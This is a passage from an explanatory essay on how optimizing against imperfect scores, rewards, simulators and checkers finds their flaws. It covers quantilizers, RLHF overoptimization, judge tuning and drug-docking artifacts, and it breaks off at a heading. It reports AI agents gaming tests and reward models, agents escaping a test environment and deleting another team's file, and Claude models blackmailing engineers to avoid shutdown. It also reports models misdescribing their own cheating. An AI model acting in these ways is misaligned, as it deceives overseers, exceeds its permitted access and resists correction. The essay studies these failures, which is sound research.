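With κ at one in a million and *C* = 100, this comes to about 1%. If every ratio were at most 100, the limit would be 0.01%. The average version is much weaker because an average of 100 allows one rare answer to become 10,000 times more likely.

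Two similar quantities appear when developers change the model itself. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward in terms of the reward's error and a coverage factor. It notes that bounded rewards limit the error, but the coverage factor can still be arbitrarily large.

### Quantilizers

If the largest density ratio limits the damage, one could design a system that caps that ratio. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed such a system, the *quantilizer*, in 2015. It ranks the options in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to each option's original probability. Since it only discards options and scales up the probabilities of the rest, no option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. According to MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), the expected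 damage from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution.

In the running example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 returns the top-scoring failure exactly 0.1% of the time, about the same as best-of-1,000. But its average pick ranks in the top 0.05% by score, compared with the top 0.1% for best-of-1,000. Taylor proved more generally that, for a given limit on the density ratio, no method gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

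A smaller *q* raises the expected score but can also raise the risk. Suppose the scores of ordinary options follow a standard normal distribution, and the score omits only the harm from the failure, which is 1,000 units. The expected hidden harm is then 0.001 under the base distribution and at most 0.001/*q* under quantilizing.

| *q* | Average score | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
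| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The guarantee improves at first and then collapses, because the score rises slowly while the possible harm grows tenfold with each row.

This calculation depends on the hidden effects being harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers hidden effects that can also be good, assuming that the base distribution consists of human demonstrations whose hidden effects are acceptable on average. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, quantilizing offers the best guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or imitating the demonstrations. If they are unlimited in both directions,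 only exact imitation has any guarantee, because huge benefits may cancel huge harms in the demonstrations, and a quantilizer might discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones.

For an AI that acts freely in the world, unlimited effects in both directions seem the more realistic assumption. The companion essay *When to use quantilization* reaches that conclusion for fully general, autonomous tasks but leaves open whether quantilizers suit some narrower tasks that are still important. For those tasks, doing slightly better than a human would have to be enough, and people would have to express everything important in either the score or the demonstrations.

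Carey also tested the idea in three simulated environments. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score was how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. In all three environments, the maximizer scored high but performed badly, and quantilizers performed better. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks with a theoretical guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

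A more basic objection is that a quantilizer is no different from a perfect optimizer limited to short strategies. If the base distribution consists of random programs, a strategy that takes *b* bits to write down has a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵇ. A quantilizer with *q* slightly below that must therefore score at least as well as the best *b*-bit strategy. Conversely, a list of about 2ᵇ random draws will probably contain a strategy from the top 2⁻ᵇ, and *b* bits can specify its position on the list. Each system can therefore match the other's score, to within a fixed number of bits. Few people would trust a superintelligent optimizer merely because its output was short, so by this argument they shouldn't trust a quantilizer either.

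The equivalence is about scores, but the case for quantilizers is about harm that the score leaves out. The contents of the base distribution also matter. A limit on length doesn't exclude "build a maximizer and let it decide", because that strategy is short. But if people almost never do this, a quantilizer based on human behavior will almost never do it either, unless *q* is tiny. The objection does succeed against a quantilizer based on random programs, where dangerous short strategies are already common.

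The remaining problem is finding a base distribution one can trust. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model trained on human writing, drawing about 1/*q* outputs and keeping the best. The essay is pessimistic because drawing 1/*q* samples gives only log₂(1/*q*) bits of selection, and whatever makes the system more powerful also weakens the guarantee. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems not based on such a model, and that the bigger worry was that the training data might be unsafe to begin with.

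Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The two-step failure above is one way this can happen. A quantilizer that makes a new choice at every step has a limit of 1/*q*² after two steps and 1/*q*¹⁰ after ten.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

All of these bounds start from the failure rate in ordinary cases, and measuring a one-in-a-million rate directly takes millions of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn from queries that produced harmless answers but could have produced harmful ones. Such a query may have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. Developers can often calculate this chance, which Jones and colleagues call the query's *elicitation probability*, from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

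"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" examines how the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows with the number of queries. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behavior being tested for. Picking the highest is best-of-n applied to inputs, with riskiness as the score. The paper finds that −log *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law in *n*, where *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. It fits the law to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extrapolates to larger numbers of queries.

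Suppose, with invented numbers, that −log *Q* is 16 for the riskiest 1% of queries and 8 for the riskiest 0.1%, so that it halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of a thousand queries then has about a 1-in-3,000 chance of causing harm, and a tester who tries each query once will probably see no harm. If this halving continues, the chance is about 2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 37% for the riskiest of a million.

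In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used the riskiest of 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also tried fitting a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all 900 queries, which amounts to predicting extreme cases from typical behavior. The bell curve underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the riskiest queries. The gap was larger when they forecast how often developers' instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar answers. Forecasts from the riskiest queries were typically off by a factor of about 11, and those from the bell curve by a factor of more than 10,000.

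So ordinary samples can predict rare behavior if one looks at the right part of them. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. They did not study what happens when users adapt their queries to the model or put it to new uses.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) later showed that the method can badly underestimate risk when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use. For all eleven language models tested, the method underestimated the chance that a response to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The paper proposes training models so that their risks are easier to extrapolate. In two small experiments, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

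Density ratios can also help with measurement. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. Researchers sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. The method works only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm as the original, so a failure that appears in neither version's samples will still go unnoticed.

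### Training on cases close to the test

Developers can train away a failure once they find it, but the test that revealed it may then stop being informative. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe such a case at the AI company Anthropic, where some Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Most of the safety training for those models had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the shortage of safety training with tools was largely responsible for the failures.

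Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in which the AI always declined to misbehave. The average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1%. A developer who looked only at this test would have thought the problem almost solved, but training on examples so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits.

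A very different dataset worked better, made up of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice but is never tempted itself. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations reduced misbehavior on the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

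No density-ratio bound could have predicted this. The advice data contains no situations in which an AI can blackmail someone, so the ratio is infinite and good behavior in that data guarantees nothing about them. The improvement carried over anyway because of how the model generalizes, and only testing on cases unlike the training data could reveal that. Kutasov and colleagues report that the later model Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail tests and others like them, but they say they can't rule out harmful actions in scenarios that their evaluations miss.

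## Training a model against an imperfect score

Best-of-n searches again for every question. Developers can instead train the model to give high-scoring answers on the first try, most often through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Training is harder to analyze. Best-of-n makes an answer at most *n* times more likely, but training has no such fixed limit. The model's answers also keep changing during training, so the reward model scores answers that are less and less like the ones people rated.

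### From ratings to a trained policy

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the usual procedure. It starts from a *reference policy*, a model that already follows instructions. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, usually assuming that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

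P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

A score difference of 1 means raters prefer A about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Finally, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This step repeats many times.

The reward model learns only from the pairs that raters saw. Zhao notes that if all the rejected answers were obviously bad, it may learn to prefer a certain format but learn little about subtle factual errors. In one of Zhao's examples, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. That choice doesn't show how much the rater values caution over brevity, or how they would compare two longer answers. The reward model will still score longer answers. If those scores are high, training will make the policy produce more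 of them, and soon most of the policy's answers may be unlike any that raters have compared.

### The KL penalty

With the KL penalty included, training tries to maximize

(average reward) − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *p*),

where *p* is the reference policy, *π* is the new one, and *β* sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero shows that *r*(*y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)] must be the same for every answer *y*, which gives

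*π*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*.

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a large *β* the policy hardly changes, and as *β* approaches zero it gives only the highest-scoring answer. Practical algorithms approximate this solution from samples. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, rearranges the formula so that developers can train on people's choices without a separate reward model.

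The formula limits the density ratio when rewards are bounded. If all rewards lie within a range of width *R*, no answer becomes more than e^(*R*/*β*) times as likely as before. With *R* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000. Halving *β* squares the limit, to about 485 million.

The KL divergence also gives a bound on the damage. If the reward model's errors all lie within a range of width *W*, a policy at KL divergence *d* can add at most *W*√(*d*/2) to the average overestimate, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). This is a tenth of *W* at *d* = 0.02, but it is at least *W* when *d* is 2 or more, so the bound then rules nothing out.

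A policy can move far from its starting point in a harmless direction, so distance alone doesn't show how badly it exploits the reward. Wahi gives an example that starts with three equally likely answers, of which the reward model overrates only the second. One policy reaches a KL divergence of 0.28 by favoring the first answer, and the average overestimate shrinks. Another reaches only 0.013 by shifting toward the second answer, and the overestimate grows.

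### A rare answer takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which the reward is 60% true quality and 40% a feature unrelated to quality.

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The third answer is the worst, but it has the highest reward because it gets full marks on the irrelevant feature. That answer is rare, so the reward model still looks good in ordinary use, where the correlation between reward and true quality is 0.88.

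To find the trained policy, multiply each base probability by e^(reward/*β*). At *β* = 0.1 the three products are about 241, 60 and 12, which correspond to probabilities of 77%, 19% and 4%. Repeating this for smaller values of *β* gives:

| *β* | Share of answer 3 | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
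| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Training helps at first because it replaces answer 2 with answer 1, and the reward model ranks those two correctly. Once answer 2 has almost disappeared, the only remaining way to raise the reward is to replace answer 1 with answer 3. True quality then falls by more than half while the average reward rises by only 0.02, so a developer who watched the reward would see slow, steady progress.

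As 1/*β* increases, average true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and true quality *among the current policy's answers*, so quality peaks when this covariance falls to zero. In the example, the covariance is positive at the start and reaches zero near *β* = 0.035. By *β* = 0.01, nearly every answer is 1 or 3, and the correlation is close to −1. A developer can therefore use a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's answers to predict whether training will help at first, but needs new ratings of the current policy's answers to know whether more training will help. If the reward is exactly the true quality, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so average quality never falls.

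Rarity gives less protection than one might expect. Answer 3 overtakes answer 1 when e^(0.02/*β*) exceeds 0.49/0.02, which happens once *β* drops below about 0.006. If answer 3 were 20,000 times rarer, with a base probability of one in a million, the crossover would come at about 0.0015, only about four times lower. These figures describe the exact optimum, but real training reinforces only answers that it samples, and there is evidence that policy gradients, the usual training method, are largely unaffected by very improbable errors.

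### Measuring the rise and fall

*Overoptimization* means pursuing a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment on it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

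The gold score usually rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves that fitted the change in gold score were

- *d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-n,
- *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method and depend on the size of the proxy. The first curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and the second at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). If the curves hold that far out, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline.

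Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. In their setup, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

The gold model was also a simplification, since it lacked the fatigue and inconsistency of human raters. More recent measurements vary more, and in the best-of-n tests by Gui and colleagues, a decline was the exception. But those tests covered only selection from a fixed model, so they don't show how often reinforcement learning goes past its peak.

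### Tuning the prompt instead of the weights

Developers can also train a system without changing the model's weights. In *prompt tuning*, as the term is used here, one language model rewrites the instructions given to another, a judge scores the results, and the loop keeps whichever version scores best. The judge is often a language model too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running such loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment.

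In one compliance task, the judge checked whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and gave heavy weight to certain standard phrases. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those phrases. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding actual defects.

The evidence for the exact size of this jump is weak, because the figures come from single runs and the compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases each. No single set of fewer than 20 cases can give both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates must either cover different numbers of cases or combine several test sets. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, because readers can see the boilerplate in the prompt.

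Another failure involved a state nobody had tested. Wahi was tuning a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimizer replaced its entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could not read the judge's new output, so it recorded a default score of 3 for everything. Human scores were closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimizer selected the broken prompt. A person discovered the problem later.

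These loops usually ran for only about five rounds. Measured by the number of options compared, the optimization pressure was very weak, far less than in best-of-1,000. But the optimizer is a language model that can read why earlier attempts failed, so it doesn't have to find a flaw by luck. A bound based on the number of samples is therefore of little use for this kind of search.

Prompt tuning also produced gains that look real. On Wahi's largest test set, one round of tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 cases held out from tuning. The similar gains are evidence against memorization, but weaker evidence against phrase-matching, because the same judge scored both groups and a trick that inflated scores on one would probably inflate them on the other.

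A judge tuned on a small set of examples can look more accurate on them than it is in general. Wahi tuned a judge until it matched the reference score exactly on 80% of 15 code directories, but it did so on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a tuned judge that looked for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. It raised false alarms on 2 of 22 complete notes (9.1%) during development and on 49 of 224 new ones (21.9%). Luck may explain much of this gap. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 21.9% would raise two or fewer false alarms in 22 notes about 11% of the time, and a search over many prompts tends to pick those that did well by chance.

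Different kinds of optimization can also build on each other. Suppose a new prompt raises the frequency of a flawed answer from one in 100,000 to one in 100, and that answer gets the top score. Best-of-64 would return it about 0.06% of the time with the old prompt and about 47% of the time with the new one. If developers then train on the selected answers, the flaw becomes part of the model. Wahi's second paper therefore recommends testing the combined system even when each part has passed its own tests.

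### How often current models cheat

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Current AI agents do it at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

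Gray Swan counts more than tampering with a score as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent may have met the stated goal and ignored everything else without trying to fool a grader, much like the apprentice in Yudkowsky's flooding example.

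The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier studied cheating in cybersecurity tests, where models search for hidden text and must stay within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 broke the limits in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Asking the models about it afterwards was a poor check, since AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules.

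Rankings can change from one test to another. AISI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol falls between those for its two predecessors, but the evaluation group METR detected more cheating in it than in any public model it had previously evaluated, Forkast reports. The studies use different tasks and definitions, so comparing their percentages makes little sense.

Cheating can also take a model well outside the situation its developers prepared. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It also describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

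### Were the hacks rare before training?

If a model cheats in half its runs, the flaw is common enough for a few dozen tests to expose. But these rates are for finished models. The argument about rare situations concerns how common the hacks were before optimization, because that determines whether ordinary testing could have given a warning.

Wahi's comparison of optimization methods shows the difference with five possible answers and two faulty reward models. The first overrates two poor answers that together make up 4% of the base distribution. As training pressure increases, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40. The second overrates a worthless answer that makes up half of the base distribution, and true quality falls from the start. In ordinary cases, the correlation between reward and true quality is 0.93 for the first and −0.43 for the second, so a routine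 accuracy check would approve the first and reject the second.

The known cases include both common and rare situations. In some of Wahi's early benchmark runs, the agents could open files left over from previous tests, and they copied the expected answers. The runs with copied answers scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to the files. The copying was repeatable and began as soon as the files were available, so it was hardly rare. The code judge with no scoring guide is closer to the rare, untested situations the argument describes, since nobody would have written such a prompt on purpose.

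A hack that is common after reinforcement learning could have had almost any frequency before it. Suppose a hack earns 1 more unit of reward than every other output and *β* is 0.1. At the optimum, its odds are about 22,000 times higher than under the reference policy. A hack that began in one in a million outputs ends up in about 2% of them, and one that began in one in a thousand ends up in about 96%.

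Common hacks are especially easy to reinforce on hard tasks. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of runs and always succeeds when it does. If its honest attempts succeed 25% of the time, cheating accounts for 17% of all successes. If honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, cheating accounts for 84%. Training that rewards success would then mostly reward cheating, even though the agent cheats no more often. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. That share could easily come from a lower rate of cheating among all runs.

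The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is. The models therefore probably didn't simply inherit their current cheating rates from their pretraining text. The conclusion doesn't show whether later training taught the models new hacks or made them use familiar ones more often.

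To find out, researchers would need to count the same hacks in the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The method in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) would suit this well. It plants detectable loopholes in each coding task, so a program, rather than a person or another model, can count how often a model uses them. Efroni uses it to compare finished models and to test whether warnings in the prompt also prevent hacks that the warnings don't mention.

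## Planning and search by the system itself

Some systems search through options while in use, after their training has finished. A robot may compare thousands of movements before making one, and a design program may score billions of molecules before a chemist makes any. Actually trying every option would take too long, so these systems rely on an *evaluator* to score them, which can be a learned model of the world, a physics calculation or a program that checks answers. A strong search finds whatever the evaluator scores highly, including options it scores highly by mistake.

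### How planning finds a model's errors

A planner with a learned model repeatedly proposes plans, uses the model to predict the result of each, and carries out the plan with the best predicted result, or just its first step. Developers usually train the model on records of past behavior, so its predictions are most reliable for situations that came up often.

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned a map of 10,000 possible moves, and the map is correct for 99.9% of them. Of the ten mistakes, five show an open passage as blocked, and five show an impassable one as open. The false blockages do little harm, because the robot goes around them. The false openings look like shortcuts, so the robot heads for one whenever it seems to shorten the trip. A robot that tried moves at random would hit a false opening about once in 2,000 moves, but a planner could hit one on most trips. The robot loses only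 a few seconds if it can back away, correct its map and plan again, but if the false opening is a loading dock with a drop behind it, the robot falls before it can replan.

The density-ratio bound gives little protection when a planner builds its plan one move at a time. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a good algorithm can find the top-scoring one without listing them all. A planner that picks this plan makes it 10²⁰ times more likely than it would be under random moves. This applies to systems with an explicit planner. It is less clear whether language models also search internally.

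### An agent that fooled its own simulator

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulator of a scene from the video game Doom. In this scene, monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the player has to survive for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. The simulator learned to imitate the game from recordings of an agent that moved at random. An evolutionary algorithm then trained the new agent's controller by varying its settings and favoring the versions that survived longest in the simulator.

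In some early runs, the controller learned to move so that the simulated monsters never fired. In others, it made their fireballs vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the simulator is wrong. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which a player never sees. The controller was a tiny network, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) mentions, so this kind of exploitation doesn't require a very capable system.

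A setting called temperature controls how random the simulator's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at several temperatures and then tested them in the real game, where random movement scores about 210 on average.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
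| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The top two rows are weaker evidence about search than they appear to be, although they look like the best examples of exploitation. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, reports that any policy learned in such a simulator gets a perfect score most of the time. The simulated monsters hardly ever fired, so the simulator was wrong about ordinary play, and comparing it with a few recorded games would have exposed the problem. The smaller drop at a temperature of 1.00 may be a better example of the problem of rare states. Slightly more randomness removed it, probably because a trick that depends on a precise flaw stops working when the simulator responds unpredictably. Still more randomness made the simulated game too hard, and both scores fell.

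Ha and Schmidhuber also mention work in which researchers train a policy inside a model and then continue training it in the real environment. This exposes the model's errors, but it makes sense only where early failures do little harm.

### Overestimated actions in offline reinforcement learning

A system can make a similar mistake without simulating anything. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of how people drove, and can't try anything itself. Many methods estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. If the records show that this action earned a reward *r* and led to situation *s*′, the method moves its estimate toward

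*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions *a*′ available next, and *γ* is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is a small search. It covers actions that nobody took in the records, and it favors those with inflated estimates.

The inflation can build up over many steps. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. Each situation offers ten actions, and the estimated value of each action has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 0.15 too high on average. The formula passes that excess back to the previous step, where another maximum adds another 0.15. With *γ* = 0.99, the total settles at about 15, or 150 times the standard deviation of a single estimate.

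An agent that learns by acting would try the overrated action, receive no reward and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't make that correction. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of them had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse. Since the data were identical, a shortage of good examples can't explain the gap. Later methods mostly try to prevent this failure by lowering the estimated value of actions that appear rarely in the data, an approach called pessimism.

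### Searching billions of molecules

Chemists looking for new drugs use *docking* programs, which calculate how a molecule might fit into a pocket on a protein and score how tightly it should bind. They then make and test a few of the top scorers. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of purchasable molecules in listed libraries at close to 100 billion, with more than 4 trillion available on demand. Researchers typically consider only the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a library, or less. Picking one molecule out of 4 trillion takes about 42 bits of selection, about twice as many as making a one-in-a-million answer typical.

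A scoring flaw that hardly matters when a program screens a small library of molecules can ruin the screen of a large one, even though the program is equally accurate on a random molecule in both. Suppose one molecule in a million triggers an error that scores it above every real binder, and chemists test the top 100. A library of 3 million contains about three such artifacts, so about 97 of the tested molecules got their scores without the error. A library of 3 billion contains about 3,000, so all 100 tested molecules are artifacts.

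Real docking programs have flaws of this kind. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, compared a library of 3 million in-stock molecules with libraries of over a billion. The best scores improved with the logarithm of library size, but the larger libraries also produced more of the rare molecules with falsely good scores. A later review, *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*, describes the same pattern and calls for techniques to limit the effect of these false scores.

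One such technique is to rescore the top-scoring candidates with a different method. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on molecules that had docked well to AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. The second method flagged 39 of them as likely artifacts and passed 89. In the laboratory, none of the 39 measurably inhibited the enzyme, while 57% of the 89 did. The top of the list contained many errors, and a second evaluator with different weaknesses could find many of them.

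Larger libraries have nevertheless given better results so far. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a screen of 7 million molecules with one of 2.6 billion. The larger screen produced about 200 times as many high scorers, its hits bound more tightly, and the share of tested molecules that worked rose as the docking score improved. The paper cautions, however, that only 34 molecules from the smaller library were tested. That caution seems right given *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), by Liu, Mailhot and colleagues, which compared AmpC screens of 99 million and 1.7 billion molecules. They tested 44 molecules from the smaller screen and 1,521 from the larger, and the hit rate was twice as high in the larger. But the hit rate varied widely among random groups of a few dozen of those 1,521 molecules.

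These results count against the strongest version of the argument, that more search should eventually turn up only errors. In these cases, a better docking score still indicated better binding, even among the rarest molecules. But the libraries people will search next are over a thousand times larger, and nobody can tell from the current trend where it will stop.

### Designing proteins with learned predictors

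Docking at least calculates its scores from physical structure, but protein designers often use an evaluator trained on laboratory measurements. Those measurements may cover only a small group of similar proteins among those the designers want to search. A protein 100 amino acids long has 1,900 variants that differ from it in one position, and a laboratory could measure them all. There are about 1.8 million variants with two changes and about 10²⁶ with ten.

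Suppose ten of the single changes each improve binding but make the protein less stable, by too little to matter alone. A predictor that adds up the effects of single changes will recommend making all ten. The combined loss of stability may then cause the protein to unfold and bind nothing. Every measurement was correct and the predictor fitted all of them, so testing it on more single changes would not have revealed the problem.

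Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, propose retraining the predictor as the search moves. They give more weight to training examples that resemble the current candidates, in proportion to a density ratio between the candidates and the original data, so that the predictor uses its capacity on the region being searched. But reweighting adds no new measurements, and if the search has moved far from the original data, the retrained predictor may depend on a handful of examples.

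In *Is Novelty Predictable?* (2023), Fannjiang and Listgarten explain that protein designers must go beyond a model's data to find anything new, but will probably produce useless proteins if they trust the model too far outside that data. A laboratory can be fairly bold, because a protein that unfolds in a test tube wastes little more than the time spent making it.

### Programs that exploit a weak checker

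In mathematics and programming, the evaluator is often another program. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite code, runs and scores each version, and builds on the versions that do well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its use on a range of mathematical problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the checker tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Others arose because an inexpensive and unreliable language model was used to judge part of the answer.

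To see how a loophole of the first type works, suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at every multiple of 0.001. The function

*f*(*x*) = 1 − 3 sin²(1000π*x*)

equals 1 at every tested point and −2 halfway between them. Someone who wrote down ordinary smooth functions would almost never produce it by accident, so the checker could work well for years. If dipping below zero improves the score, however, a long search has good reason to end up with functions like this one.

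The designer can close this loophole with a stricter test. If the function's slope never exceeds *L* in size, the function can't fall by more than 0.0005 × *L* between a tested point and the midpoint between it and the next one. So a checker that first proves a limit on the slope, and then requires *f* to be at least 0.0005 × *L* at each tested point, can't accept a function that goes negative in between. The function above has slopes of up to about 9,400, so it would need to reach 4.7 at the tested points to pass, and it reaches only 1. The stricter checker also rejects some functions that never go negative.

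A checker can also be reliable because it takes little of the program's output on trust. In a geometry example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), AlphaEvolve's code only proposes where to put the centers of circles. A separate program rejects malformed answers and computes the radius itself. If that program is correct, the proposals can come from any method. The paper leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they care about and to turn the best examples into general proofs.

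### When the checker is sound

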